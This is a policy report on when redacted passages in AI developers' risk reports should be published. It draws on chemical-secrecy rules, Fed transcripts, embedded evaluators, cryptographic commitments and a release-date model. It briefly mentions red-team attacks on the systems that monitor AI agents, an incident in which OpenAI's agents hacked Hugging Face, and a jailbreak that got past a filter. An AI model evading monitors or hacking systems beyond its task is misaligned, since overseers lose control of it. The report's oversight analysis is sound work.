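The trial also covers flaws found by Big Sleep, an AI system that Google DeepMind developed with Project Zero. So far, Google has kept the same 90 days whether AI or people find the flaw. AI could create pressure to lengthen or shorten that period. Manufacturers will want more time if AI finds flaws faster than they can fix them, but 90 days of secrecy will protect users less if attackers use AI to find the same flaws. The 97.7% figure comes from before AI systems were finding many flaws, so it is a poor guide to how manufacturers will cope now.

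### What makes expiry work

| Rule | Period | How secrecy can continue | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA | 10 years; several categories never expire | Company applies and EPA agrees, any number of times | Claims began expiring in June 2026 |
| Delaware court papers | Older than 3 years is presumed stale | Party proves a specific harm that outweighs the public interest | SpaceX had to reveal figures up to 2020 |
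| EU business secrets | 5 years, by presumption | Company proves that the information is still essential to its position | Evonik failed to prove this, after years of litigation |
| Software flaws (Project Zero) | 90 days | Manufacturer releases a fix, which adds up to 30 days | 97.7% fixed by the deadline as of 2020 |

The software deadlines have the best record, probably mainly because the people who want to publish already have the information. Project Zero doesn't need to request a document, win a case or wait for an official. When a TSCA claim lapses or a European business secret reaches five years old, the company loses a legal argument for secrecy, but somebody else still has to release the text. The SEC's old confidentiality orders and the Commerce Department's ten-year designations have the same weakness.

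Who gains from delay also matters. Project Zero publishes a flaw if the software company misses the deadline, so the company has a reason to hurry. A chemical company gains extra secrecy if EPA is late, and nobody at EPA has a strong reason to hurry on the public's behalf. A rule for AI reports could avoid this by letting a redaction lapse when a developer's renewal request is late or incomplete. Deciding what should happen when the regulator is late would be harder, because automatic release could expose something dangerous that an official hadn't read yet.

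The Delaware order shows the value of asking for specific evidence. AI developers use phrases like "competitively sensitive" to justify redactions, but that phrase failed for SpaceX's older figures because the company couldn't show what harm disclosing them would do now. TSCA sets a similar standard for new claims, and EPA's rejections suggest that many companies can't meet it. Letting a company reuse its old justification at renewal weakens that standard when secrecy should be harder to defend because time has passed.

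But short periods may not work as well for AI reports as the deadlines have for software. The 97.7% figure measures how often companies fix flaws, not how often they accept publication of something they would rather hide. Software companies want their products to be secure anyway, and publishing a flaw does them much less harm once they have patched it. An AI developer gains nothing from the publication of a secret training method, and no patch can reduce the harm. It would have a strong reason to renew confidentiality for as long as the rules allowed, as the owners of valuable chemical secrets presumably will.

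## Does delayed publication still hold anyone to account?

Even when a redaction expires on schedule, the text comes out after people have made decisions that it might have changed. By then, it can only reveal a mistake, show who made it and help others avoid it. The prospect of publication may also lead people to take more care over words that outsiders will eventually read. The best evidence on this comes from the US Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate committee learned in 1993 that the public would read its discussions about five years after each meeting.

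### Decisions that a late report misses

The time for making decisions about an AI model can be short. The Indian Express lists three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased when METR published its assessment in November. The table tracks the first of them, codenamed Model 2.

| Date in 2026 | Decision or event | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| July | Model 2 finishes training; the FRONTIER Act enters the House | |
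| 14 August | | Anthropic's risk report on February to July |
| 30 September | METR's president testifies to the Senate in writing | |
| 20 October | | METR's review of the risk report's section on misalignment |
| 5 November | | METR's findings on acceleration, without most of the best evidence |
| 18 November | Anthropic sets the price of its shares | |
| No date set | | The evidence Anthropic removed from METR's findings |

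The first decision was whether to use Model 2 inside Anthropic. METR's report gave the model's codename at least three months after training ended. By then, unreleased models were already speeding up the company's research. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that when a model helps to build its successor, oversight could make a difference only during the delay before disclosure.

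The Senate testimony also came too early to draw on METR's findings. METR's researchers had been working at Anthropic for seven weeks, but METR's confidentiality policy prevented public comment on what they had learned there. METR's president wrote about incidents involving AI agents, and senators received the findings on acceleration five weeks later.

Investors had METR's conclusions, but not most of the evidence, for 13 days before the share sale. They still paid $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors may well have read faster progress as good news, so disclosure that satisfies them won't necessarily protect anyone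 else.

Shareholders can do little when delayed publication reveals bad news. The Tech Portal notes that Anthropic's co-founders control 50.1% of the vote and that a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Other shareholders can sell their shares or sue, but US law generally gives them at most three years from the offering to sue over false statements in a registration filing. A longer redaction could outlast that right. A redaction that expired within a year might worry the co-founders more, because they have agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to 365 days, and bad news could reduce the value of those shares before they can sell.

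Safety results may also be unavailable when a model is released to the public. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about its safety tests, and OpenAI published no system card at all for GPT-4.1, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. The article quotes Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who wants companies to disclose new abilities closer to when they notice them. If a late report reveals a problem, a company can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

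### What late scrutiny can change

METR's reviews have led to corrections, but usually too late to affect the decision under review. In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the company to update the public text to match the later one. In May, METR (2026) expected similar changes to the February risk report. People were already using Opus 4.6 by then, so the corrections improved the public record but came too late to affect the model's release.

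The August risk report shows how an overly firm claim can spread before it is corrected. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research greatly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa contrasts this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version left out this important doubt. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated the firmer claim the same day, long before METR published its correction.

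In METR's view, Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by 15 July. The threshold is meant to give people time to prepare, but METR's disagreement became public 16 weeks after that date, and the delay used up some of the preparation time.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Since the 1970s, staff of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, had taped its meetings to help them write the minutes. Most members believed that only the minutes were kept. In October 1993, under pressure from a congressman, its chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the staff had also kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. It didn't formally extend the policy to future meetings until February 1995, but from November 1993 members assumed that the public would eventually read what they said. Greenspan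 had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used this surprise to test his warning. They studied the 19 members who were serving when the news came out, comparing the four years before the change with the four years after it. They counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together, to measure how many subjects each member raised and how closely these matched the subjects their colleagues raised.

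The researchers analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members give their views of the economy, which they have spent weeks preparing. In the second, they respond to the chairman's proposal on interest rates, so they have to improvise more.

| Average change per member after November 1993 | Review of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% (weak evidence) | +30% |
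| Statements | No clear change | −16% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53% | +45% |

On average, members spoke longer, cited more figures and, when they discussed interest rates, questioned each other less. These changes could have other causes. The economy changed during the period, and after 1993 the Fed lightly edited the transcripts, which may have removed short interruptions.

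To deal with this, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings, which cancels out anything that affected everyone equally. Economic theory predicts that newcomers will respond more strongly to publication, because they have more of a reputation to build and outsiders know less about their ability.

The results support both the hope and the fear about openness. In the review of the economy, newcomers increased their use of numbers much more than veterans did. For two members 20 years apart in experience, the gap between their increases was about half the average number of figures a member had used before the change. Newcomers also broadened the range of subjects they covered, relative to veterans. The researchers call this discipline because it suggests that people prepared better.

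In the discussion of interest rates, the same gap in experience was associated with drops equal to about a third of the earlier average for statements and about half for questions. Newcomers also covered fewer subjects and became slightly less likely to disagree with Greenspan, which the researchers call conformity.

To weigh the two effects, the researchers measured how often colleagues later talked about the subjects a member had raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, particularly with Greenspan, so they think better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. This finding is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates.

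The study is unusually relevant to redactions because it compares publication after five years with what members had believed was permanent secrecy. A five-year delay was evidently short enough to change how people behaved straight away, though the study can't show whether a one-year delay would have worked better. It also suggests that delayed publication affects behavior only if people are fairly confident it will happen. Nothing in California's SB 53 gives AI developers a reason to expect that a redacted passage will ever be published.

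Delayed publication would probably discipline people at an AI company less than it did at the Fed. The Fed's transcripts name each speaker, whereas a company's risk report usually presents a collective view, so an individual has less reputation at stake. Newcomers at the Fed also responded more than veterans, and the executives who approve a model's release are more likely to be veterans.

Staff at an AI company can also avoid leaving a record more easily, because they can move an awkward conversation to an unrecorded call. The Fed's committee takes care to do its business in formal meetings, where a tape recorded whatever members said. Greenspan visited some members privately beforehand, but the results were stronger for the presidents of the regional banks alone, who worked outside Washington and had less chance to take part in such talks.

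### When being watched makes experts worse

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005), an earlier paper by one of the three researchers, explains why openness might backfire. In its model, an expert receives a private hint about the right choice and wants an employer to think well of their ability. The employer can see whether the choice turned out well. Prat examines whether the employer should also see what the expert chose.

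In Prat's example there are two equally likely situations, A and B, and the right choice is the one that matches the situation. Each expert receives a hint about which situation it is. Half of the experts are able, and their hints are always right in A but no better than a guess in B. The other experts' hints are no better than a guess in either situation. A hint of A is therefore a sign of ability, since three-fifths of the experts who receive one are able, compared with one-third of those who receive a hint of B.

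If the employer sees only whether the expert was right, the expert does best by following the hint and is right five times in eight. Now suppose the employer also sees the choice and expects experts to follow their hints. An expert with a hint of B then looks better by choosing A:

- If the situation is A, the employer raises the estimated chance that the expert is able to two-thirds. Choosing B would have cut it to zero, because an able expert never misses A.
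- If the situation is B, the employer puts the chance at one-half whichever choice the expert made.

Experts therefore ignore their hints and all make the same choice. They are right only half the time, and the employer learns nothing about which experts are capable.

This happens only when one hint is a much better sign of ability than the other. In the example, experts would follow their hints again if the able ones misread B at most a quarter of the time, instead of half the time. Revealing the choice would then help the employer judge ability without doing any harm.

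Prat also shows that the risk of being seen to be wrong discourages bluffing. The more likely the employer is to see the consequences of the experts' choices, the more safely it can reveal the choices too. He concludes that choices shouldn't become public before their consequences do. This is a reason for delay even when there are no secrets to protect, but delay doesn't always prevent bluffing. In the example above, the experts bluff even though the employer always sees the consequences.

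The promise of secrecy also has to be believable. The employer always gains by looking once the expert has chosen, so it will be tempted to break that promise. Something similar happened to the Fed's members in 1993, when remarks they had thought were private became due for publication.

In AI safety, the expert might be a tester who has to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. If millions of people use the model, many kinds of failure will show up within months, and the tester's reasoning could be published then. However, several years without a rare catastrophe are only weak evidence about whether the tester was right, so testers have a reason to give the answer that people expect from a competent colleague. Waiting longer won't help much, but releasing the test results would, because other experts could then check the judgement without waiting for a disaster.

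### Would companies look for fewer risks?

A company that must publish whatever it finds may choose not to investigate. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analysed this problem for ordinary products in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). If companies know the same amount either way, consumers are better off when disclosure is compulsory. But companies may investigate more when they can keep bad results private, and in some cases the extra knowledge benefits society more than compulsory disclosure would.

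Companies could also keep testing but write less clearly about what they find. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Even with that exception, lawyers may prefer a vague sentence to a precise one that could turn out to be wrong. After the press coverage of Anthropic's informal staff polls on productivity, a manager might also reasonably hesitate to run another.

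AI companies' conduct counts against the strongest version of this fear. Anthropic disclosed that it had left filters off contractors' conversations for eleven months. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company also raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic published both although it could have expected bad publicity.

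Companies have also invited outsiders to look for faults. METR lists two such exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. In each, testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. They found new weaknesses both times, and METR announced them publicly. According to Sam McCandlish's post in ETV Bharat, Anthropic started the project that led to METR's November assessment because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

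But Anthropic had some control over what METR published about it. It heavily redacted the November assessment. It could also have vetoed the October review of its section on misalignment, although Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it removed nothing and that their conclusions didn't change. These cases suggest that a company will let people look for problems when it can limit what they publish. They are weaker evidence about what it would do if a law set a release date that it couldn't change.

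They also include only the problems that somebody looked for and disclosed, so they don't show which tests a company decided not to run. A better way to measure the chilling effect would be to compare the tests that the same developers ran before and after a publication duty began, such as SB 53's in January 2026. Even then, it would be hard to separate the law's effect from that of newer, more capable models.

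### Duties to test and to keep records

The most direct reply is to make testing compulsory, so that a company can't avoid a bad result by not testing. US chemicals law bars companies from hiding safety studies and also lets EPA order a company to test a chemical. A similar rule could require an AI developer to publish a list of planned tests before it finishes training a model, and then to report a result for each test or admit that it hadn't run it.

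A fixed list of required tests would need frequent revision. According to the blog, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have become saturated, meaning that models score too highly for the tests to distinguish between them. A developer could also put little effort into a required test and get a reassuringly low score, so someone would have to check how well the test was run as well as whether it was run.

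Record-keeping duties help with evidence that people might otherwise lose or never write down. SB 53's duty to keep redacted text covers only information that reached a draft of the published document. A broader duty could cover the logs of every safety test, including tests the developer left out of its report. Software produces these logs automatically, so staff can't avoid creating them by choosing to talk in person. For decisions made in conversation, the law could require the developer to write a short statement of why it released a model and whether anyone objected. People would still be careful about what they put in the statement, but investigators could compare it with the logs.

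Liability could also reduce a company's incentive to avoid looking for risks. Polinsky and Shavell found that the disclosure rule makes no difference when a company must pay for all the harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless, because ignorance doesn't reduce what it owes. Liability works less well for catastrophic risks, because the damage could exceed the company's assets.

Regulators can also treat test evidence differently from internal discussion. At the Fed, openness improved the prepared part of the meeting but inhibited the part where members had to respond to one another. A developer could publish its test results and methods early and release the record of its internal debate later, with names removed. This would protect a junior engineer who disagreed with the chief executive, but it would also weaken the concern for reputation that seems to have made the Fed's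 newcomers prepare more carefully.

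## Who checks during the secret period, and what makes the release happen?

If a redacted passage won't be published until 2028, members of the public who have to judge the model in 2026 depend on whoever can read the full text in the meantime. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, and six companies told the White House they would hire auditors. These arrangements settle who may read the secret material but do little to get it released.

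### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works on a developer's premises with nearly the same access as an employee. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may share information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built.

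METR's team can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can insist on redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may tell the public whether it thinks the redactions were justified. For METR's November assessment, by contrast, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public.

The new terms belong to the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic could therefore stop SecureBio from publishing its review, although it says it may give SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

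METR's embedded team also works in isolation. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This lowers the risk of a leak, but METR complained in November that too few experts could examine ambiguous evidence, and the isolation keeps the number at six.

Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator, so the bank can't remove the examiner, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

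OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of what Altman had promised. Under the terms Apollo has described, six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

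Apollo's rule on conversations is more worrying, because Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can refuse to attest, though Apollo may then report the refusal. A worried engineer's account might therefore never enter the report, in which case it would not be released when the redactions expire.

### Who pays and who chooses

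The companies choose their own evaluators. The first that Anthropic named was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund Faculty's work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses, a condition Accenture doesn't appear to meet.

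More than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed the letter. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the letter also calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Reuters saw a contract, of a kind already in use, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

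METR takes no money from AI companies and doesn't seem to need it, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to its August funding update. But it still needs the companies to give it access. With Redwood Research, another nonprofit, METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation was meant to take two days but took six, over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The two groups stood by their findings, but acknowledged that their wish not to deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

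Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, that fear could limit what an embedded evaluator learns.

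Letting the government choose evaluators would cause other problems. Trump administration officials had distrusted many evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI. Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

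### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, and no detailed standards for what an auditor must test.

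At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors' reports go to the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish them.

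From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The federal FRONTIER Act could override that law before the first audit.

### Checks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, can request an external review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August edition, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR still reviewed two sections by arrangement with the company, so the trust's power would matter most if Anthropic stopped inviting reviewers.

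Anthropic's policy also requires its executives, board and trust to approve major advances in capability. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers this one of the most important commitments but notes that Anthropic can change the policy at any time.

Employees are another check. For its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic let its general technical staff read the text it had removed. People who work on the systems every day may notice a misleading redaction sooner than a visiting reviewer would. They can't publish the removed text, but California's whistleblower rules protect some of them if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. Anthropic could make redactions easier to check by highlighting them in the staff copy.

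### Subpoenas and the FTC inquiry

A body with legal powers can investigate a company without its permission. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency was seeking documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce it.

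The FTC could compare a redacted passage with what the company told the public. If the passage contradicted a reassuring published sentence, the FTC might have evidence of deception. But the public might never see the passage. Documents that the FTC compels a company to hand over in an investigation are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and the company can ask for them back when the case ends. Usually the public sees only what the FTC puts in a complaint or settlement.

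Congressional committees can also subpoena documents, and they have more freedom to publish them. A letter from a single senator is much weaker. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter in which he asked OpenAI to say by 24 September whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. OpenAI had no legal duty to meet that deadline.

Investigators usually start after something has gone wrong, and they have to know what to ask for. A public list of what each developer has withheld would help them work that out.

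### An itemised log of redactions

US courts faced a similar problem in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973). Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had requested government reports on how agencies managed their staff, and the government refused, claiming broadly that the documents were exempt. The appeals court reasoned that Vaughn couldn't argue about documents he hadn't read, so the judge had to search them alone for weak claims. The court told the government to divide the documents into parts and match each withheld part to a specific exemption and justification.

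The resulting list is called a Vaughn index. The public learned something about the secret testing framework from the index in the Protect Democracy case, even though the government released none of the pages.

A log for AI reports and compute contracts would also need an end date for each item. Two invented entries might look like this:

| | Safety report, item 7 | Compute contract, item 12 |
|---|---|---|
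| What is missing | Two paragraphs on how a jailbreak got past a filter | The price per chip-hour, in three places |
| Reason | Misuse | Competition |
| Specific harm | The same trick works on two models still in service | The supplier's other customers would demand the discount |
| Does a published conclusion depend on it? | Yes, the rating of the filter | No |
| First withheld | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
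| End of secrecy | When the developer fixes the filter, and by 1 December 2027 at the latest | 1 December 2028 |

Recording when the developer first withheld an item keeps the developer from restarting the time limit by repeating the redaction in a new report. The answer to the question about conclusions shows readers which redactions matter most, and an outside reviewer should check it.

Sometimes even a description would reveal the secret. In freedom-of-information cases, a judge can let an agency explain such an item in a statement that only the court reads. A developer could likewise put the full explanation in a sealed part of the log and publish only the general reason, the length of the passage and the end date.

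A log limited to deleted passages would omit evidence that was never in the report, such as the full results of Anthropic's survey of 16 staff. Developers should also list any unpublished evidence that a published conclusion relies on.

### A copy outside the company

A developer that holds the only copy of the full text can lose, alter or destroy it before the release date. Software buyers have long dealt with a similar risk through escrow. The seller deposits its source code with an independent agent, who gives it to the buyer if the seller goes out of business or stops maintaining the product. A custodian could similarly hold the full text of a redacted report and publish each passage when its secrecy ends.

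But a custodian can leak data. In May 2026 a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished evaluation data accessible, including some sensitive output from AI companies' models that METR had put in the same database by mistake. Attackers were probing METR's systems at the time. METR took the faulty connection down early in the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. The attackers tried the connection, but METR (2026) found no sign that they had discovered the bug or reached the data. An independent researcher reported the bug.

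A custodian that only stores files can keep them encrypted and offline, but METR needs its data for daily work and can't lock it away. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest safeguards for people who have to read secret material, such as on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically and records of who opened each file. They think measures like these can probably keep the risks manageable.

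The developer could also divide the decryption key among several custodians, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose any two of five custodians should be able to recover the key. The developer turns the key into a number, draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and gives each custodian one point on the line. Any two custodians can use their points to redraw the line and find the key. One custodian alone can't, because many lines pass through a single point. The real method uses arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a single point gives no hint of the key. If the developer instead used a curve that takes three points to determine, three custodians would have to cooperate, and the text could still be decrypted if two of the five lost their shares.

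### A fingerprint of the full text

Readers also need to know that the text they get in 2028 is the text the developer removed in 2026. A cryptographic commitment lets them check this without trusting the developer or the custodian. It works as follows:

1. The developer saves the complete, unredacted file in its final form.
2. It generates a long random string and puts it in front of the file.
3. It runs both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 letters and digits.
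4. It publishes the fingerprint with the redacted report and gives the file and the random string to the custodian.
5. On the release date, the custodian publishes the file and the string. Anyone can run them through the same function and compare the result with the old fingerprint.

If the developer has changed even a comma, the fingerprints won't match. Finding two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts (roughly 3 followed by 38 zeros), far more than any computer could make.

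The random string prevents guessing. Without it, if the hidden passage were only a number from 1 to 1,000, an outsider could fingerprint every possibility and see which one matched. Passages with different end dates need separate fingerprints and random strings, because readers can check the fingerprint of a whole file only once they have the whole file. The custodian must also preserve the exact file, since resaving it in a newer format would change its fingerprint.

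A matching fingerprint shows that the file hasn't changed since the developer made the fingerprint, but not that the file was true or complete. A developer can fingerprint invented test results or a report with a chapter missing. An outside reviewer can help by fingerprinting the copy it read and publishing that fingerprint under its own name. Readers could then confirm that they had the same text as the reviewer, although the reviewer might have missed an error.

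Hash functions can also weaken with age. In 2017 researchers from Google and a Dutch institute produced two different PDF files with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, an older function. For a long secret, the developer could publish fingerprints from two functions with different designs, so that a forger would have to defeat both. At the 3 December meeting, officials and AI companies discussed the companies' recent cryptographic discoveries. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes their view that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but a 20-year redaction needs protection well beyond the immediate future.

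A fingerprint also doesn't force anyone to release the file. If the developer and every custodian lose it, nobody can rebuild the text from the fingerprint's 64 characters. Cryptographers have tried to make release automatic with time-lock puzzles, which anyone can solve but only through a very long calculation. In 1999 Ronald Rivest of MIT set one that he expected to take about 35 years. A Belgian programmer solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. Faster computers would make the release date of an AI report just as unpredictable, and nobody could extend the secrecy if the text were still dangerous.

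### The default and the renewal body

The custodian should have a standing instruction to publish each passage on its end date unless it has received a decision to extend the secrecy. The developer would have to apply for an extension some months before that date, and a late or incomplete application would fail.

The harder case is when the developer applies on time and the renewal body is late. Under the EPA's rule, the information then stays secret. For AI, the default could depend on the reason for secrecy recorded in the log. A price could become public on schedule, because the worst result is a commercial loss. Jailbreak instructions could stay secret for one more fixed period, with a public notice that the decision is overdue, and a court could then order the body to decide.

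The renewal body shouldn't include the developer, an evaluator that depends on the developer for access, or an agency that asked for the secrecy. It needs people who understand the models and can judge whether a trick still works or a price still matters. It should also hear from someone who wants the text released, because most redactions won't attract a news organisation with lawyers the way SpaceX's did in Delaware. The US court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance has a partial solution. Since 2015 it has had a panel of outside experts with security clearances, and it normally appoints one to advise it when a case raises a new or significant legal question. An AI renewal body could appoint a similar expert to read the redacted passage and argue for its release.

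Routine renewal is probably the most likely way for the mechanism to fail. If every application to renew succeeds, the end dates in the log have no effect, as has largely happened with secret patents. The body could require new evidence of harm each time, publish its reasons with any sensitive details removed, and report how many applications each developer made and how many succeeded. These reports would at least let the public see if a developer was renewing every item.

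The number of cases should be manageable, but the body would need a permanent staff and not just occasional meetings of senior officials. If the leading developers published 40 reports a year with 15 redactions each, and applied to renew half of those redactions, the body would have 300 decisions to make a year. The US panel that hears classification appeals decided 14 in a year, while the EPA has averaged about 1,200 decisions a year on chemical secrets.

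### Penalties, bankruptcy and mergers

A fine for late release has to exceed what the developer gains by delaying. A single penalty of $1 million would hardly affect a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, so a daily fine that keeps growing until release makes more sense. If a developer deliberately destroys a passage, the regulator could presume that the missing text was unfavourable. US federal courts can do this when someone deliberately destroys electronic evidence that the other side needed. The custodian should also face penalties for losing or leaking a file, or developers will reasonably refuse to hand over anything sensitive.

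Fines don't work well on a bankrupt company, which may have no money left to pay them. The person in charge of its assets has to raise money for its creditors, and secret training methods may be among the most valuable things left to sell. They would be worth less if the custodian were about to publish them, so the creditors would have good reason to ask a court to stop the release. A law that sets the release date would be harder to escape than a contract between the developer and the custodian. The custodian should also receive the files when the redacted report comes out, while the company can still afford to cooperate.

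When two companies merge, the new company generally inherits their obligations, including any duty to publish, but a buyer of selected assets often does not. A developer could therefore sell a model, its training records and related secrets to a company that had never promised to release anything. To prevent this, the rule should apply to whoever owns the secrets, with the original end date. Custodians can also go bankrupt or be sold, possibly to the developer whose files they hold. If the decryption key is divided among several custodians, the others could still publish the files when this happens to one of them.

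## How long should each part of a report or contract stay confidential?

A custodian can publish a hidden passage on time only if somebody has chosen the date. One date for a whole document would suit few of its parts, because the right period for a passage depends on how quickly the harm and the benefit of publishing it each fade.

### A model of the release date

The model here is this report's own illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers that go into it. Suppose that a passage, once public, does some harm every month by helping attackers or competitors. It also does some good every month by letting outsiders hold the developer to account. Both shrink as the passage ages. When it is t months old:

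- harm per month = h₀ × 2^(−t/a)
- benefit per month = b₀ × 2^(−t/c)

Here h₀ and b₀ are the monthly harm and benefit at the start. The half-lives, a and c, are the number of months that the harm and the benefit take to fall by half. If the harm starts higher but fades faster (h₀ > b₀ and a < c), the two become equal at

t* = log₂(h₀/b₀) / (1/a − 1/c)

where log₂ counts doublings, so log₂(8) is 3. Each month of publicity before t* does more harm than good, and each month after it does more good than harm, so t* is the best time to publish.

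| Invented example | Harm ÷ benefit at the start | Half-life of harm (months) | Half-life of benefit (months) | Best release date (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method that ages quickly | 8 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| Training method that ages slowly | 8 | 12 | 24 | 72 |
| Price in a contract | 2 | 12 | 60 | 15 |

The top row is easy to check by hand. If the harm starts at 8 and the benefit at 1, then after 24 months the harm has halved four times and the benefit once, leaving both at 0.5.

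The confidentiality period depends much more on how fast the harm from disclosure fades than on how large it is at first. In the top row, doubling the initial harm adds only 8 months to the period, but doubling the harm's half-life adds 48. People who disagree about how harmful a disclosure would be can therefore still choose similar dates if they agree on how quickly the harm fades.

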